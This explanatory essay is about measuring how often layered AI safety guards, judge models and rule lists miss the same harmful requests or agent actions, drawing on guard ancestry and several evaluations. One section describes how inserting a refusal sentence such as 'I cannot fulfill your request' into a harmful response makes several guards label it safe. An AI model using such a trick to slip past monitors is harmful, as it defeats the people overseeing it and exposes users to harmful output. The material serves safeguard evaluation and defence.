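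In one program, the two methods had quite different weaknesses. One fault was missed by only 15% of the code readers but 94% of the testers, and another by 81% of the readers but 28% of the testers. On average, readers missed 44% of this program's faults and testers 49%. Multiplying these averages gives 21.7% as the share of faults that a reader and a tester would both miss, but using the measured difficulty of each fault gives 17.9%. In the other program, the covariance was slightly positive, and the pair would both miss 19.9% instead of the predicted 19.4%.

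Mixing the methods was the better choice in both programs. In the program with positive covariance, two code readers would both miss 23.5% of the faults, while a reader and a tester would both miss 19.9%. So a different kind of check can be worth adding even when its errors are somewhat correlated with the existing check's errors. However, these joint figures are calculations that assume the two checks succeed or fail independently on any given fault. Each program also had only eight faults, so a few different ones could have changed the sign of the covariance.

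Yang's safeguards for AI agents may be a present-day example. The judge models' misses overlapped heavily, but the median phi for the rule list paired with a judge was only 0.01 when escalations counted as misses. This would be expected if different actions are hard for text patterns and language models. But on a third-party test set, where every layer missed most of the harmful actions, Yang found that the rule list and a judge were about midway between independence and complete overlap. Two methods may therefore have different weaknesses on one set of requests but share more of them on another.

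A second layer also has to catch enough requests on its own. Suppose a developer pairs one of the layers from the example with a new layer that misses 60% of every type of request. The new layer's errors are independent of the first layer's because its miss rate is the same for every type, but together the two layers miss 2.9% of requests, compared with 1.6% for two layers with the same weaknesses.

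### Noise that both layers share

In the models above, two layers err independently on any given request, but real safeguards may share weaknesses. For instance, two guard models might both underrate harm in requests written as fiction, and so miss the same requests even among those that are equally hard overall.

In a simple model, each safeguard estimates how harmful a request is and blocks it if the estimate reaches a threshold. The estimate is the true level of harm plus noise, which is anything else that moves the estimate, such as an unusual choice of words. If the same features push two safeguards' estimates in the same direction, their noise is correlated.

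Consider requests whose true harm lies exactly at both thresholds, so that the policy only just requires stopping them. Each layer's reading is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, so each layer misses half of these requests. If the noise is independent, both miss a quarter. If the two readings follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable bell curve) with correlation $r$, a standard result gives

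$$P(\text{both miss}) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{2\pi}.$$

Subtracting the quarter expected under independence and dividing by 0.5 × 0.5 gives

$$\phi = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(r).$$

For $r = 0.5$, phi is 1/3, and a third of the requests get past both layers. Phi is lower than $r$ because a verdict records only which side of the threshold a reading fell on.

The next table keeps $r$ at 0.5 and moves the requests away from the threshold. Distance is in standard deviations of the noise.

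| True harm | Each layer misses | Layers disagree | Both miss | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the threshold | 50% | 33% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 1 above | 16% | 19% | 6.3% | 0.28 |
| 2 above | 2.3% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.16 |

As requests get closer to the threshold, the layers disagree more often and also miss more requests together. Both can increase because each layer misses more requests, and the other layer either misses the same request or catches it, which counts as a disagreement. Both outcomes are rare when each layer misses only 2.3% of requests, but both can be common when each misses half.

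Two layers that disagree on a third of borderline requests cover some of each other's gaps, but they can still both miss many requests. In the top row of the table, both layers let another third through. Frequent disagreement shows that the layers aren't copies of each other, but an evaluator can infer little about the joint miss rate from it without also knowing how often each layer misses.

Ambiguous requirements similarly caused both isolated and shared faults in one of the software experiments that Bishop reviews. Experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection system for a nuclear reactor. Comparing the finished programs revealed faults that all came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in only one program, where a comparison would expose them, and two appeared in two programs. An ambiguous safety policy could plausibly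 lead safeguards to interpret some requests differently and to misinterpret others in the same way.

### Pooled and residual correlation

Two layers can miss the same requests because those requests are hard for both, or because the layers have something else in common. The pooled correlation, which is the phi coefficient calculated over all requests, combines both effects. The residual correlation is the association that remains among requests of equal difficulty.

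The example with clear and borderline requests can include both. Keep the miss rates as they were, but suppose that phi within the borderline group is 1/3 instead of zero. Both layers now miss 24% of the borderline requests instead of 16%. The joint miss rate over all requests is the sum of three parts:

$$\underbrace{0.24\%}_{\text{multiplication}} + \underbrace{1.37\%}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{0.80\%}_{\text{residual}} = 2.41\%.$$

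The pooled phi rises from 0.29 to about 0.47.

The pooled correlation shows how often both layers will miss a request in a given mix of traffic. Someone estimating the risk of a stack needs this figure, whatever the cause of the overlap. The residual correlation helps a developer decide what to change, because it shows whether one layer's miss still predicts the other's once the difficulty of the request is known. In the example, replacing the second layer with one that shares no noise with the first, but for which the same requests are hard, would remove only the 0.80 points. To reduce the 1.37 points, the developer would need a layer for which different requests are hard, or a way to make the borderline requests easier, perhaps by giving the layers more context or a clearer policy.

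A residual correlation of zero therefore does not justify multiplying miss rates. In the original version of the example, the residual correlation was zero in both groups, and multiplying the miss rates still underestimated the joint miss rate by a factor of nearly seven.

The two correlations are hard to separate in practice. Nobody can observe a request's difficulty directly, and estimating it well would take many independently built safeguards of the same kind. An evaluator can sort requests into rough groups instead, but requests within a group will still vary in difficulty, and that variation will look like residual correlation. In the railway data, with a separate difficulty for each fault, two code readers would both miss 24.4% of the faults in the two programs combined. When Littlewood and colleagues sorted the faults into two classes and treated all faults in a class as equally hard,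 the figure was 20.7%. Estimates of how much of the overlap between safeguards is due to difficulty therefore depend heavily on choices such as how finely to group the requests.

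## Finding out what the safeguards have in common

If two safeguards miss the same requests more often than difficulty alone explains, they probably share something, such as a base model or a set of training labels. Developers can look for what the safeguards share before running any tests, because papers and model cards (the fact sheets published with many models) record much of it. They can use these records to work out which pairs of safeguards to distrust and which requests might expose a common weakness, but not to calculate phi.

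### Seven things to list

For each safeguard, including the main model's refusal training, the developer lists the base model, the text it was trained on, the safety examples, the source of their labels, the written policy, any teacher models, and the benchmark used to set the blocking threshold. The developer then marks each item as shared, different or unknown for every pair of safeguards. Many companies don't publish their training data, so "unknown" will be common and shouldn't count as "different". The list should also include earlier versions of a safeguard, since successive versions of one model can refuse almost the same requests.

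The base model is the general-purpose language model that developers train further to make a guard. It supplies most of the guard's knowledge of slang, languages and technical terms. If the base model doesn't know a drug's street name, two guards built on it may both allow a request to buy the drug under that name. Their shared misses would then cluster on particular terms or languages, and using the drug's ordinary name in the request would correct both verdicts.

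Different base models can still have the same gaps if they learned from similar web pages. Developers often filter these pages before training. If a filter removes every page that contains certain sexual words, the model rarely sees those words in medical or educational text, and a guard built on it might flag them in any context. An evaluator would then find that the same harmless words cause false refusals in guards with different base models.

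Two guards trained on the same safety examples have the same gaps in their training. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) found in *Aegis2.0* that WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training guards, contains few examples about suicide and self-harm or the sexual abuse of children. Guards trained only on that dataset have to generalise from other topics, so their shared errors should be most common in these categories.

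Shared labels are a more direct cause, because training teaches each guard to reproduce them, mistakes included. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label much of the training data in WildGuardMix, the dataset they introduced in *WildGuard*. In a check of 500 examples, GPT-4 agreed with the majority vote of human annotators on 92% of the labels for prompts but only 82% of those for harmful responses. Two guards trained on the response labels could both learn to repeat GPT-4's judgements where they differed from the annotators'. To test for this, an evaluator can have the original labeller judge the test cases and check whether the guards' shared errors match its verdicts unusually often.

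Two safeguards that apply the same written policy can also share its omissions and vague clauses. Their errors would then fall mostly under one clause, and rewriting it would change both safeguards' verdicts. Without a common document, models don't necessarily follow the same rules. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) had four models describe their safety rules in 45 categories, and all four gave the same type of rule in only five. It also found that models often broke the rules they had stated, so the stated rules are weak evidence about their verdicts.

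When one model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), the student's errors should match the teacher's, even on requests unlike the training examples. A guard can also help train the main model it will later check. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's developers used Qwen3Guard to reward a small chat model for safe responses. Such training removes harmful responses that the guard detects but can leave those it misses. If the same guard then checks the chat model's output, the remaining harmful responses will tend to be the ones it is worst at catching. An unrelated guard might catch more of them.

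The last item is the benchmark developers use to choose how strict a guard should be. Qwen3Guard can label a prompt "controversial", which developers can treat as safe or unsafe. On one benchmark, Aegis, the largest version had an F1 score of 91.4 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 76.0 when they counted as safe. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught, on a scale up to 100. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the order reversed: the model scored 68.8 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 81.3 when they counted as safe. Two developers who used OpenAI's benchmark would tend to choose the permissive setting, and their guards would let through many of the same borderline prompts. Most of the shared errors would then be misses close to the threshold, and stricter settings would remove them from both guards.

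Several of these patterns could also occur because the requests are hard. That is probably the explanation if a third safeguard that lacks the shared item misses the same requests.

### The ancestry of real guard models

Guard developers document their work unevenly. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) names the base model, the source of the prompts and the people who labelled them. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the base model and training data for many later guards, but not the source of the labels. *THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent guard that started from an existing one. HH-RLHF in the table is Anthropic's public collection of conversations that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

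| Guard | Base model | Training examples | Source of labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (Meta, 2023) | Llama 2 | Prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, with responses from a Llama model | Meta's in-house red team | Inan and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 2 and 3 (Meta, 2024) | Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 | HH-RLHF and in-house data | Not listed | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta, 2025) | Llama 4 | In-house data | Not listed | Wu and colleagues |
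| ShieldGemma (Google, 2024) | Gemma 2 | HH-RLHF and in-house data | Not listed | Wu and colleagues |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) | Mistral 7B | Mostly synthetic, plus prompts from HH-RLHF, an earlier Aegis dataset and real users | Largely GPT-4; OpenAI's moderation service for real users' prompts | Rao and colleagues |
| Aegis 2.0 guard (NVIDIA, 2025) | Llama 3.1 | Prompts from HH-RLHF and three other collections | 12 people, plus three language models for some responses | Ghosh and colleagues |
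| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba, 2025) | Qwen3 | 1.19 million human-labelled and synthetic examples | People for some; votes among Qwen models for the rest, with corrections from a Qwen3 teacher | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| ThinkGuard (2025) | Llama Guard 3 | BeaverTails, a public safety dataset | People, with explanations from GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model | Wen and colleagues |
| YuFeng-XGuard (Alibaba, 2026) | Qwen3 | A public set of 200,000 examples and in-house data | Not listed | Wu and colleagues |

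Guards from Meta, Google, NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI all drew on Anthropic's data, so the fact that two guards come from different companies is weak evidence that their training examples come from different sources. The overlap may still be small, since existing human-written prompts, including those from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, make up only 11% of WildGuard's training set. Guards trained on the same prompts can also have different labels for them, in which case they share gaps in coverage but don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

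Some shared influences are harder to see. WildGuard and the Aegis 2.0 guard come from different organisations and have different base models. But to label responses for Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues chose the combination of three language models whose labels correlated best with WildGuard's. WildGuard was trained largely on GPT-4's labels, so GPT-4 influenced both guards. Its influence on Aegis 2.0 was indirect and limited to responses in conversations that people had already marked unsafe.

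Developers also sometimes misdescribe the data they reuse. *GLiGuard* (2026) uses training data from WildGuard and describes the labels as human-annotated, although Rao and colleagues report that GPT-4 supplied many of them. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) trained small classifiers on WildGuardMix with Llama Guard 3 as their teacher, so they are related to both WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. A developer filling in the list should trace labels back to the paper that first published them.

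### Refusals that make harmful responses look safe

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a flaw in training data that may have affected several guards. The study examined two datasets for guards that classify responses. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful. Developers often create such data by having safety-trained models refuse harmful prompts and models without that training answer them. A guard trained on these examples can score well by treating refusal wording as a sign of safety, even if the rest of the response is harmful.

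To test this, Feng and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request" into harmful responses without changing anything else. They tried three refusal sentences on nine guards and counted how often at least one of the sentences changed a guard's verdict from harmful to unharmful. For comparison, they inserted three other sentences, including one saying that Paris is the capital of France.

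WildGuard's verdict changed on 37.7% of 282 harmful responses when a refusal came first, compared with 0.7% for the other sentences. The two guards trained on GR-Train changed their verdicts on 21.7% and 16.0%, compared with 5.0% and 5.7% for the other sentences. Two guards trained on Aegis 2.0 or data derived from it changed theirs on only about 5%, close to their rates for the other sentences. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, whose developers haven't published their full training data, were also vulnerable. The smallest Llama Guard 3 changed its verdict on 39.1% of harmful responses from a second test set when the refusal came last.

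These differences fit the explanation that the guards learned the shortcut from their data, but they don't prove it. The guards also differ in base model, size and training method, and Feng and colleagues didn't retrain any of them on corrected data. The comparison with Aegis 2.0 is also complicated by the 5,200 refusals and redirections its developers added, all of them safe responses. Feng and colleagues credit the greater variety of these responses for the difference, but the added responses also link refusals with safety.

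The shortcut could matter even without an attacker. A main model may begin its answer to a borderline request with an apology and then give details that the policy prohibits. The apology makes the harmful response look like a refusal, so the guard is more likely to fail too, even if the two models have no common ancestry.

Two guards with the shortcut could also fail together, but Feng and colleagues only report each guard's rate separately. If WildGuard and the larger GR-Train guard changed their verdicts independently, an inserted refusal would get about 6% of the harmful responses past both. If their changes overlapped completely, it would get 16% past both.

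Feng and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the guards. They used 300 examples per guard to identify the internal components responsible for the shortcut, then switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they searched. Across seven guards, the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The average F1 score on unaltered responses fell by 0.3 points, and most guards still recognised genuine refusals about as well as before. A developer could apply this fix to both guards in a stack, then check whether their joint misses also fall.

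### What agreement between guards can show

When little is known about the ancestry of two guards, they can be run on the same material to see how often they agree. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared three guards and four filters that developers use to clean pretraining text, running them on about 308,000 sentences from web pages that mention people's gender or origin. It measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

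Llama Guard 3 had a kappa of 0.34 with MD-Judge, a guard built on Mistral 7B, and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more closely, at 0.60, despite their different base models. Stranisci and colleagues attribute the difference to the guards' policies. On sentences that no filter had flagged, more than two-thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts were about privacy or intellectual property, while three-quarters of MD-Judge's were about toxicity and how groups are represented. Guards with different policies can disagree even when each applies its own policy correctly.

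These kappas don't show which pair shares more errors. Suppose half of a set of requests are harmful, and two guards each err on 10% of both the harmful and the harmless ones, independently. They agree on 82% of requests, mainly because both are usually right. This gives a kappa of 0.64, although phi for their errors is zero. Suppose two weaker guards each err on 30% of both kinds of request, and err together on 13.5% of all requests. Their kappa is lower, at 0.34, but their errors are more strongly correlated, with a phi of about 0.21.

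Agreement becomes informative once the evaluator also knows how often each guard errs. If every request has one correct verdict, safe or unsafe, the guards disagree exactly when one of them errs. With error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and disagreement rate $d$, this gives

$$P(\text{both err}) = \frac{e_1 + e_2 - d}{2}.$$

If two guards agree on 90% of requests, they are never both wrong when each errs on 5% of requests, but they are both wrong on 5% when each errs on 10%, and on 15% when each errs on 20%. Measuring these error rates requires correct labels. Without labels, a disagreement still shows that at least one guard is wrong and helps reviewers find cases worth checking, but it doesn't reveal the requests that both guards get wrong.

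Stranisci and colleagues had two people annotate 500 of the sentences. The annotators would have kept 91.3% of the content that the guards flagged, so some of the flags the guards agreed on were probably false alarms. But the sample deliberately included many disagreements between the systems, and the annotators judged whether text should stay in a training collection, not whether a chat service should block it.

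One of the four filters in the audit was a list of sexual words developers had used to clean a well-known web collection. Its agreement with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard (a kappa of about 0.50) was higher than either guard's agreement with Llama Guard. The guards may have picked up an oversensitivity to these words from filtered pretraining text, or the words may simply be common in sentences that their policies prohibit. All three guards also flagged sentences about transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about cisgender people. An evaluator could separate bias from differences in content by changing only the identity term in each sentence.

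Judge models raise the same problem. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gave one judge model three different prompts and found an average kappa of 0.75 across almost 2.5 million outputs. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), rewording the prompt changed verdicts about as much as switching to another judge model. A new prompt can therefore change a judge's verdicts considerably, but neither result shows whether it corrects the judge's errors.

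*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) comes closer to measuring shared weaknesses. The study reworded a safety policy and recorded which verdicts each judge changed. Pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of verdicts, but both changed their verdicts on fewer than 20% of the items where at least one did. The study calls this near-zero overlap, which is too strong. If each judge changed 5% of its verdicts, independent changes would produce an overlap of only about 3%, while an overlap of 20% would mean a correlation (phi) of about 0.30. The result rules out a strong correlation between judges in this weakness, but not a moderate one.

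### Changing one ancestor at a time

The best way to learn which kind of shared ancestry matters most is to change one and keep the rest fixed. Rao and colleagues trained six base models on the same WildGuard data. The models' F1 scores for classifying prompts in WildGuard's test set ranged only from 88.2 to 89.5.

Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) did roughly the reverse in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. They trained one base model, Llama 3.1, separately on three datasets and tested each resulting guard on all three. The table gives the F1 scores.

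| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each guard did best on the test that came with its own training data. On WildGuard's test, changing the training data moved the score by as much as 15 points, while changing the base model moved it by just over one point. Islam and colleagues used a different teacher for each dataset, so the examples and their labels may not account for the whole effect.

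In a similar comparison, Wen and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 further on the labels in BeaverTails. Its F1 score rose from 64.5 to 83.7 on that benchmark but fell slightly, from 77.2 to 75.6, on OpenAI's moderation benchmark. The guard seems to have learned the conventions of one dataset more than a general ability to recognise harm.

A developer choosing a second guard should therefore probably give more weight to different training data and labels than to a different base model. The evidence is indirect, because none of these three experiments counted how often two guards erred on the same request. Six guards with nearly equal F1 scores could make the same mistakes or mostly different ones. The railway study of code readers and testers recorded which faults each method missed, and guard research needs comparable data.

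A direct test could use two base models and two datasets with labels from different sources. Researchers would train several guards on each of the four combinations, varying the random starting point, and calculate phi for every pair on a separate set of carefully labelled borderline requests. Pairs that share neither a base model nor a dataset would provide a baseline, showing the overlap due to difficulty and other shared influences. The increase in phi over this baseline would measure the effect of the data in pairs that share only a dataset, and the effect of the base model in pairs that share only a base model. Rao and colleagues' six guards already allow part of this comparison, if their verdicts on individual requests are still available.

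## Measuring how often safeguards fail together

What two safeguards have in common can suggest that they will miss the same requests, but measuring how often they do requires counting the joint misses. The hard parts are choosing which requests to test, accounting for verdicts that change between runs, and finding enough joint misses to support a conclusion.

Yang's study of safeguards for AI agents is a good worked example, partly because it reports failed tests and withdrawn conclusions. Yang ran one rule list and four judge models on 1,119 labelled agent actions, such as shell commands and database queries. The study did not include an attacker who adapted to the safeguards.

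### The procedure

The evaluator starts with a random sample of real traffic, because phi depends on the mix of requests. A sample of only flagged requests would leave out the joint misses, which no safeguard flagged. If harmful requests are rare, the evaluator can sample some kinds of request more heavily, as long as every request has a known chance of selection and the results are weighted to account for it. People then label the sample under the full policy and mark the requests they disagree about.

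Next, every layer judges every request, including those that an earlier layer would have blocked. Each layer should receive exactly the input it gets in the real service, because even small changes in the set-up matter. When Yang's judges assessed one action per call instead of ten, about one verdict in ten changed. The input also mustn't contain hints about the label. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a giveaway word. On one test set, a judge model from the Chinese company DeepSeek missed five harmful actions without the descriptions and none with them.

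The evaluator also sends the requests to the main model with no other safeguard in place. This run shows which requests would have produced a harmful answer, and whether each layer does anything at all. Alotaibi and Ahmed found two safeguards with a phi of 1 on 800 shared prompts, which looks like a perfect correlation between two mechanisms. But neither had blocked a single prompt, so each also had a phi of 1 with no safeguard at all. (The main model's refusal training stays active in this run unless the developer has a version without it.)

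Every layer should then run several times on the same requests. Judge models can change their verdicts on identical input even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from their output. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, pairs of identical runs disagreed on 0.7% to 6.8% of verdicts across judges. The rate was 6.3% for the only frontier-scale judge, so better models don't necessarily solve the problem.

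Verdicts probably change between runs most often on borderline requests. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had one judge choose the better of two answers ten times for each of 50 prompts. The judge made the same choice every time on 40 prompts, and on the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a grading model that outputs probabilities. Across five runs, every verdict that changed had an average probability within 10 percentage points of the 50% threshold. Neither study was about safety, but a safety judge also has a threshold, and borderline requests are likely to fall near it.

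An evaluator can use the phi between two runs of the same layer as a reference point. If two judges' errors are as strongly correlated as those of one judge run twice, the second judge adds no more than a rerun would. Two runs may not be enough to establish this reference. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared three runs of an attack with no safeguard present. Phi between the runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66 on one main model, but from 0.17 to 0.50 on another. On the second model, no pair of safeguards appeared to exceed the reference after two runs, but the third run overturned this conclusion. Reruns on fixed requests should vary less, because the attack involved a random search.

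To estimate the risk to users, the evaluator should still count joint misses from single runs, because each safeguard normally runs only once on a real request. Using the majority verdict over five runs would make a safeguard look more consistent than it is in deployment.

A model that grades the main model's answers needs the same checks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's grader changed its harmful-or-not label in 4.7% of repeated pairs and refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader judged 167 of those 240 harmful, so counting refusals to grade as "safe" would have hidden many failures.

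The evaluator can now sort the harmful cases into four groups for each pair of layers. The table shows these groups for two of Yang's pairs. A verdict of "review", which escalates the action to a human, counts as a catch. Haiku and Opus are two of Anthropic's Claude models.

| Pair | Both miss | Only the first misses | Only the second misses | Both catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list, Opus | 7 | 68 | 52 | 433 |
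| Haiku, Opus | 29 | 30 | 30 | 471 |

If the errors were independent, about 8 actions would get past both the rule list and Opus, and about 6 past both judges. Phi is about −0.02 for the first pair and 0.43 for the two judges. Finally, repeating the count among requests of similar difficulty shows how much of the overlap comes from requests that are hard for any safeguard.

### The ceiling on phi

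Two layers can't miss more requests together than the better one misses alone. If $p_1$ is the lower of the two miss rates, the joint miss rate is at most $p_1$, and so phi is at most

$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}.$$

If two layers miss 2% and 20% of harmful requests, phi can be at most about 0.29. Their joint miss rate would be 0.4% if their misses were independent and 2% if they overlapped completely. Even a phi of 0.14 is halfway to complete overlap and gives a joint miss rate of 1.2%, three times the rate under independence.

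Phi also has a lower limit, and *A Linear Relationship between Correlation and Cohen's Kappa for Binary Data* (2024) gives a formula for it. When two layers each miss 10%, phi can't fall below about −0.11, so a value near zero is close to the minimum.

Because of these limits, *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) concludes that phi is not a particularly useful measure of dependence. That is a fair objection to comparing raw phis between pairs with different miss rates. But phi is still worth reporting together with its ceiling, because phi and the two miss rates give the joint miss rate exactly. In Yang's data, with "review" counted as a miss, phi was 50% of its ceiling for the median pair of judges and 2% for the median pair of a rule list and a judge.

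### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang also proposes a measure that works for stacks of any size. It asks how many independent layers, all with the same miss rate, would produce the observed joint miss rate. That common miss rate, $g$, is the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). The number of multiplication-equivalent layers is

$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln(\text{joint miss rate})}{\ln g}.$$

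Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5% and jointly miss 5.2%, which gives 2.96 / 2.25, or about 1.32 layers. For the rule list and Opus, the geometric mean miss rate is 11.9% and the joint miss rate is 1.25%, which gives 2.06 layers. The second result is slightly above 2 because their misses overlapped a little less than they would by chance.

Complete overlap doesn't always give a value of 1. When every layer misses everything that the best layer misses, the joint miss rate equals the best layer's miss rate, so the floor is

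$$\frac{\ln(\text{lowest miss rate})}{\ln g}.$$

For layers that miss 2% and 20%, the floor is 1.42. At that value, the weaker layer catches nothing that the better layer misses, but a developer who didn't know the floor might think it was helping. To compare pairs with different floors, Yang calculates where each pair's value falls between its floor and the value for independence, on a scale from 0 to 1.

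The measure describes how much the layers' misses overlap, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean that fewer harmful requests get through. Two independent layers that each miss half of all harmful requests count as two layers but let 25% through, while two layers that miss the same 1% count as one and let only 1% through.

Yang's measure also differs from the "effective votes" that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated for a panel of nine judge models. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average phi of 0.39. Kohli's formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. The formula suits panels that take a majority vote. It depends only on phi and the number of judges, so two judges with a phi of 0.43 always count as 1.40 votes. Under Yang's measure, the same two judges count as 1.31 multiplication-equivalent layers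 if each misses 10% of harmful requests, but only 1.18 if each misses 1%. Yang's measure is more relevant to a stack that fails only when every layer misses.

### One rule list and four judges

Yang's 1,119 actions come from three test sets. The developers of the rule list used the first, with 300 actions, to tune it. They wrote the second, with 630, after freezing one version of the rules, but then added rules for some of the actions that version had missed. The third, with 189, covers cloud services and other areas the rules weren't designed for. Across the three sets, 560 actions are labelled as ones to block, 379 as ones to allow and 180 as ones to allow with a warning. Only the 560 count towards the miss rates.

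The rule list has 174 text patterns. Three of the four judges are Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the fourth is OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table shows results for some of the stacks, and its floors use the stricter count, which treats "review" as a miss.

| Stack | Joint misses, "review" as catch | Equivalent layers | Joint misses, "review" as miss | Equivalent layers | Floor |
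|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku + Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Opus + Sonnet | 49 | 1.21 | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.5 + Sonnet | 5 | 1.57 | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| Rule list + Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rule list + Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rule list + all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

On the stricter count, every pair of judges is worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, and the rule list with any one judge is worth between 1.86 and 2.09. The four judges together are worth less than the rule list and one judge. They also jointly missed more actions on this count, 19 compared with between 7 and 14 for the rule list and any one judge.

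Yang also measured how many harmful actions an extra layer catches when added to three of the four judges. Across the four possible trios, adding the rule list caught a total of 86 harmful actions that the trios had let through, and adding the remaining judge caught 22. If "review" counts as a catch, the totals are 31 and 21. Even a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own, caught nine that the trios had missed on the stricter count.

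These totals combine the three test sets. On each set separately, pairs of the rule list and a judge scored higher than pairs of judges, but most of the confidence intervals overlapped. On the set used for tuning, the rule list and a judge never missed the same action, but that set had only 129 harmful actions, so their true joint miss rate could be as high as 2.8%. The rules added after the second set was written don't seem to explain the rule list's good result on that set. Its pairs were worth 1.67 to 1.74 layers there with the original frozen rules, and 1.66 to 1.82 with the additions.

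### Judges from different vendors

Pairs of GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge were worth slightly more than pairs of Claude judges, at 1.34 to 1.44 layers compared with 1.22 to 1.32. This could be because judges from different companies make more independent errors, but it could also come from differences in how the judges were run. GPT-5.5 judged the actions in batches of 90, under unrecorded conditions, while the Claude models judged them in batches of ten.

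Yang therefore added the DeepSeek judge, tested it on one action at a time and logged the model version. On 431 harmful actions from the second and third test sets, the DeepSeek judge's phi with the other judges ranged from 0.40 to 0.50, counting "review" as a miss. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 together were equivalent to only 1.26 layers, compared with 1.83 for DeepSeek and the rule list. So for these judges, changing the type of safeguard reduced the overlap much more than changing vendors, which reduced it little, if at all.

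### Unfamiliar cases and another team's test set

The rule list missed about 6% of harmful actions on each of the first two test sets but 52.9% on the third, which covers areas the rules weren't written for. The increase came from a change in the kind of action, without any attacker. A rule list that misses half of all harmful actions will let through about half of what a judge misses, even if their errors are independent. This set also makes it hard to tell whether the errors are independent, because the rule list's pairs were worth between 1.75 and 2.05 layers and the floors were already between 1.54 and 1.73.

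This result also undermined one of Yang's early conclusions, that stacks with a rule list beat stacks made only of judges. On the second test set, the stack with the rule list did significantly better in all 12 comparisons on the stricter count. On the third, it did better in only one.

All three test sets came from the project that built the rule list, so Yang also ran the rule list and three Claude judges on risky shell scripts from another team's benchmark, RedCode-Exec. All three judges returned verdicts on 558 scripts. On the stricter count, the rule list missed 431 of these, and each judge missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of the rule list and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own test sets combined. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19 on the RedCode-Exec scripts.

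It was therefore still better to pair a judge with the rule list than with another judge, but the rule list's errors were far from independent of the judges' errors. Much of the overlap seems to arise because some scripts are harder than others. Among scripts of similar difficulty, Yang found no remaining correlation in two of the three pairs that included the rule list, while the judges' errors were still correlated with each other.

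### How much of the overlap is difficulty

For each pair of layers, Yang scored an action's difficulty as the share of the other layers that missed it. Yang then compared actions with similar scores to see how much of the excess joint failure between judges could be explained by difficulty.

The share of the excess that difficulty explained depended on which layers supplied the score. When the score came from only the other two judges, difficulty explained 53.9% of the excess with "review" counted as a catch and 61.8% with it counted as a miss. Adding the rule list to the score lowered these shares to 31.8% and 48.1%. The rule list's misses are a poor indicator of which actions are hard for judges, so including them made the score less informative.

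Estimates vary even more when difficulty is measured in other ways. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured it by how often the main model gave a harmful answer with no safeguard present. Difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation between most of their safeguards on one main model, but only 34% on another. Kohli used disagreement among 100 human annotators per item, which explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer grouping.

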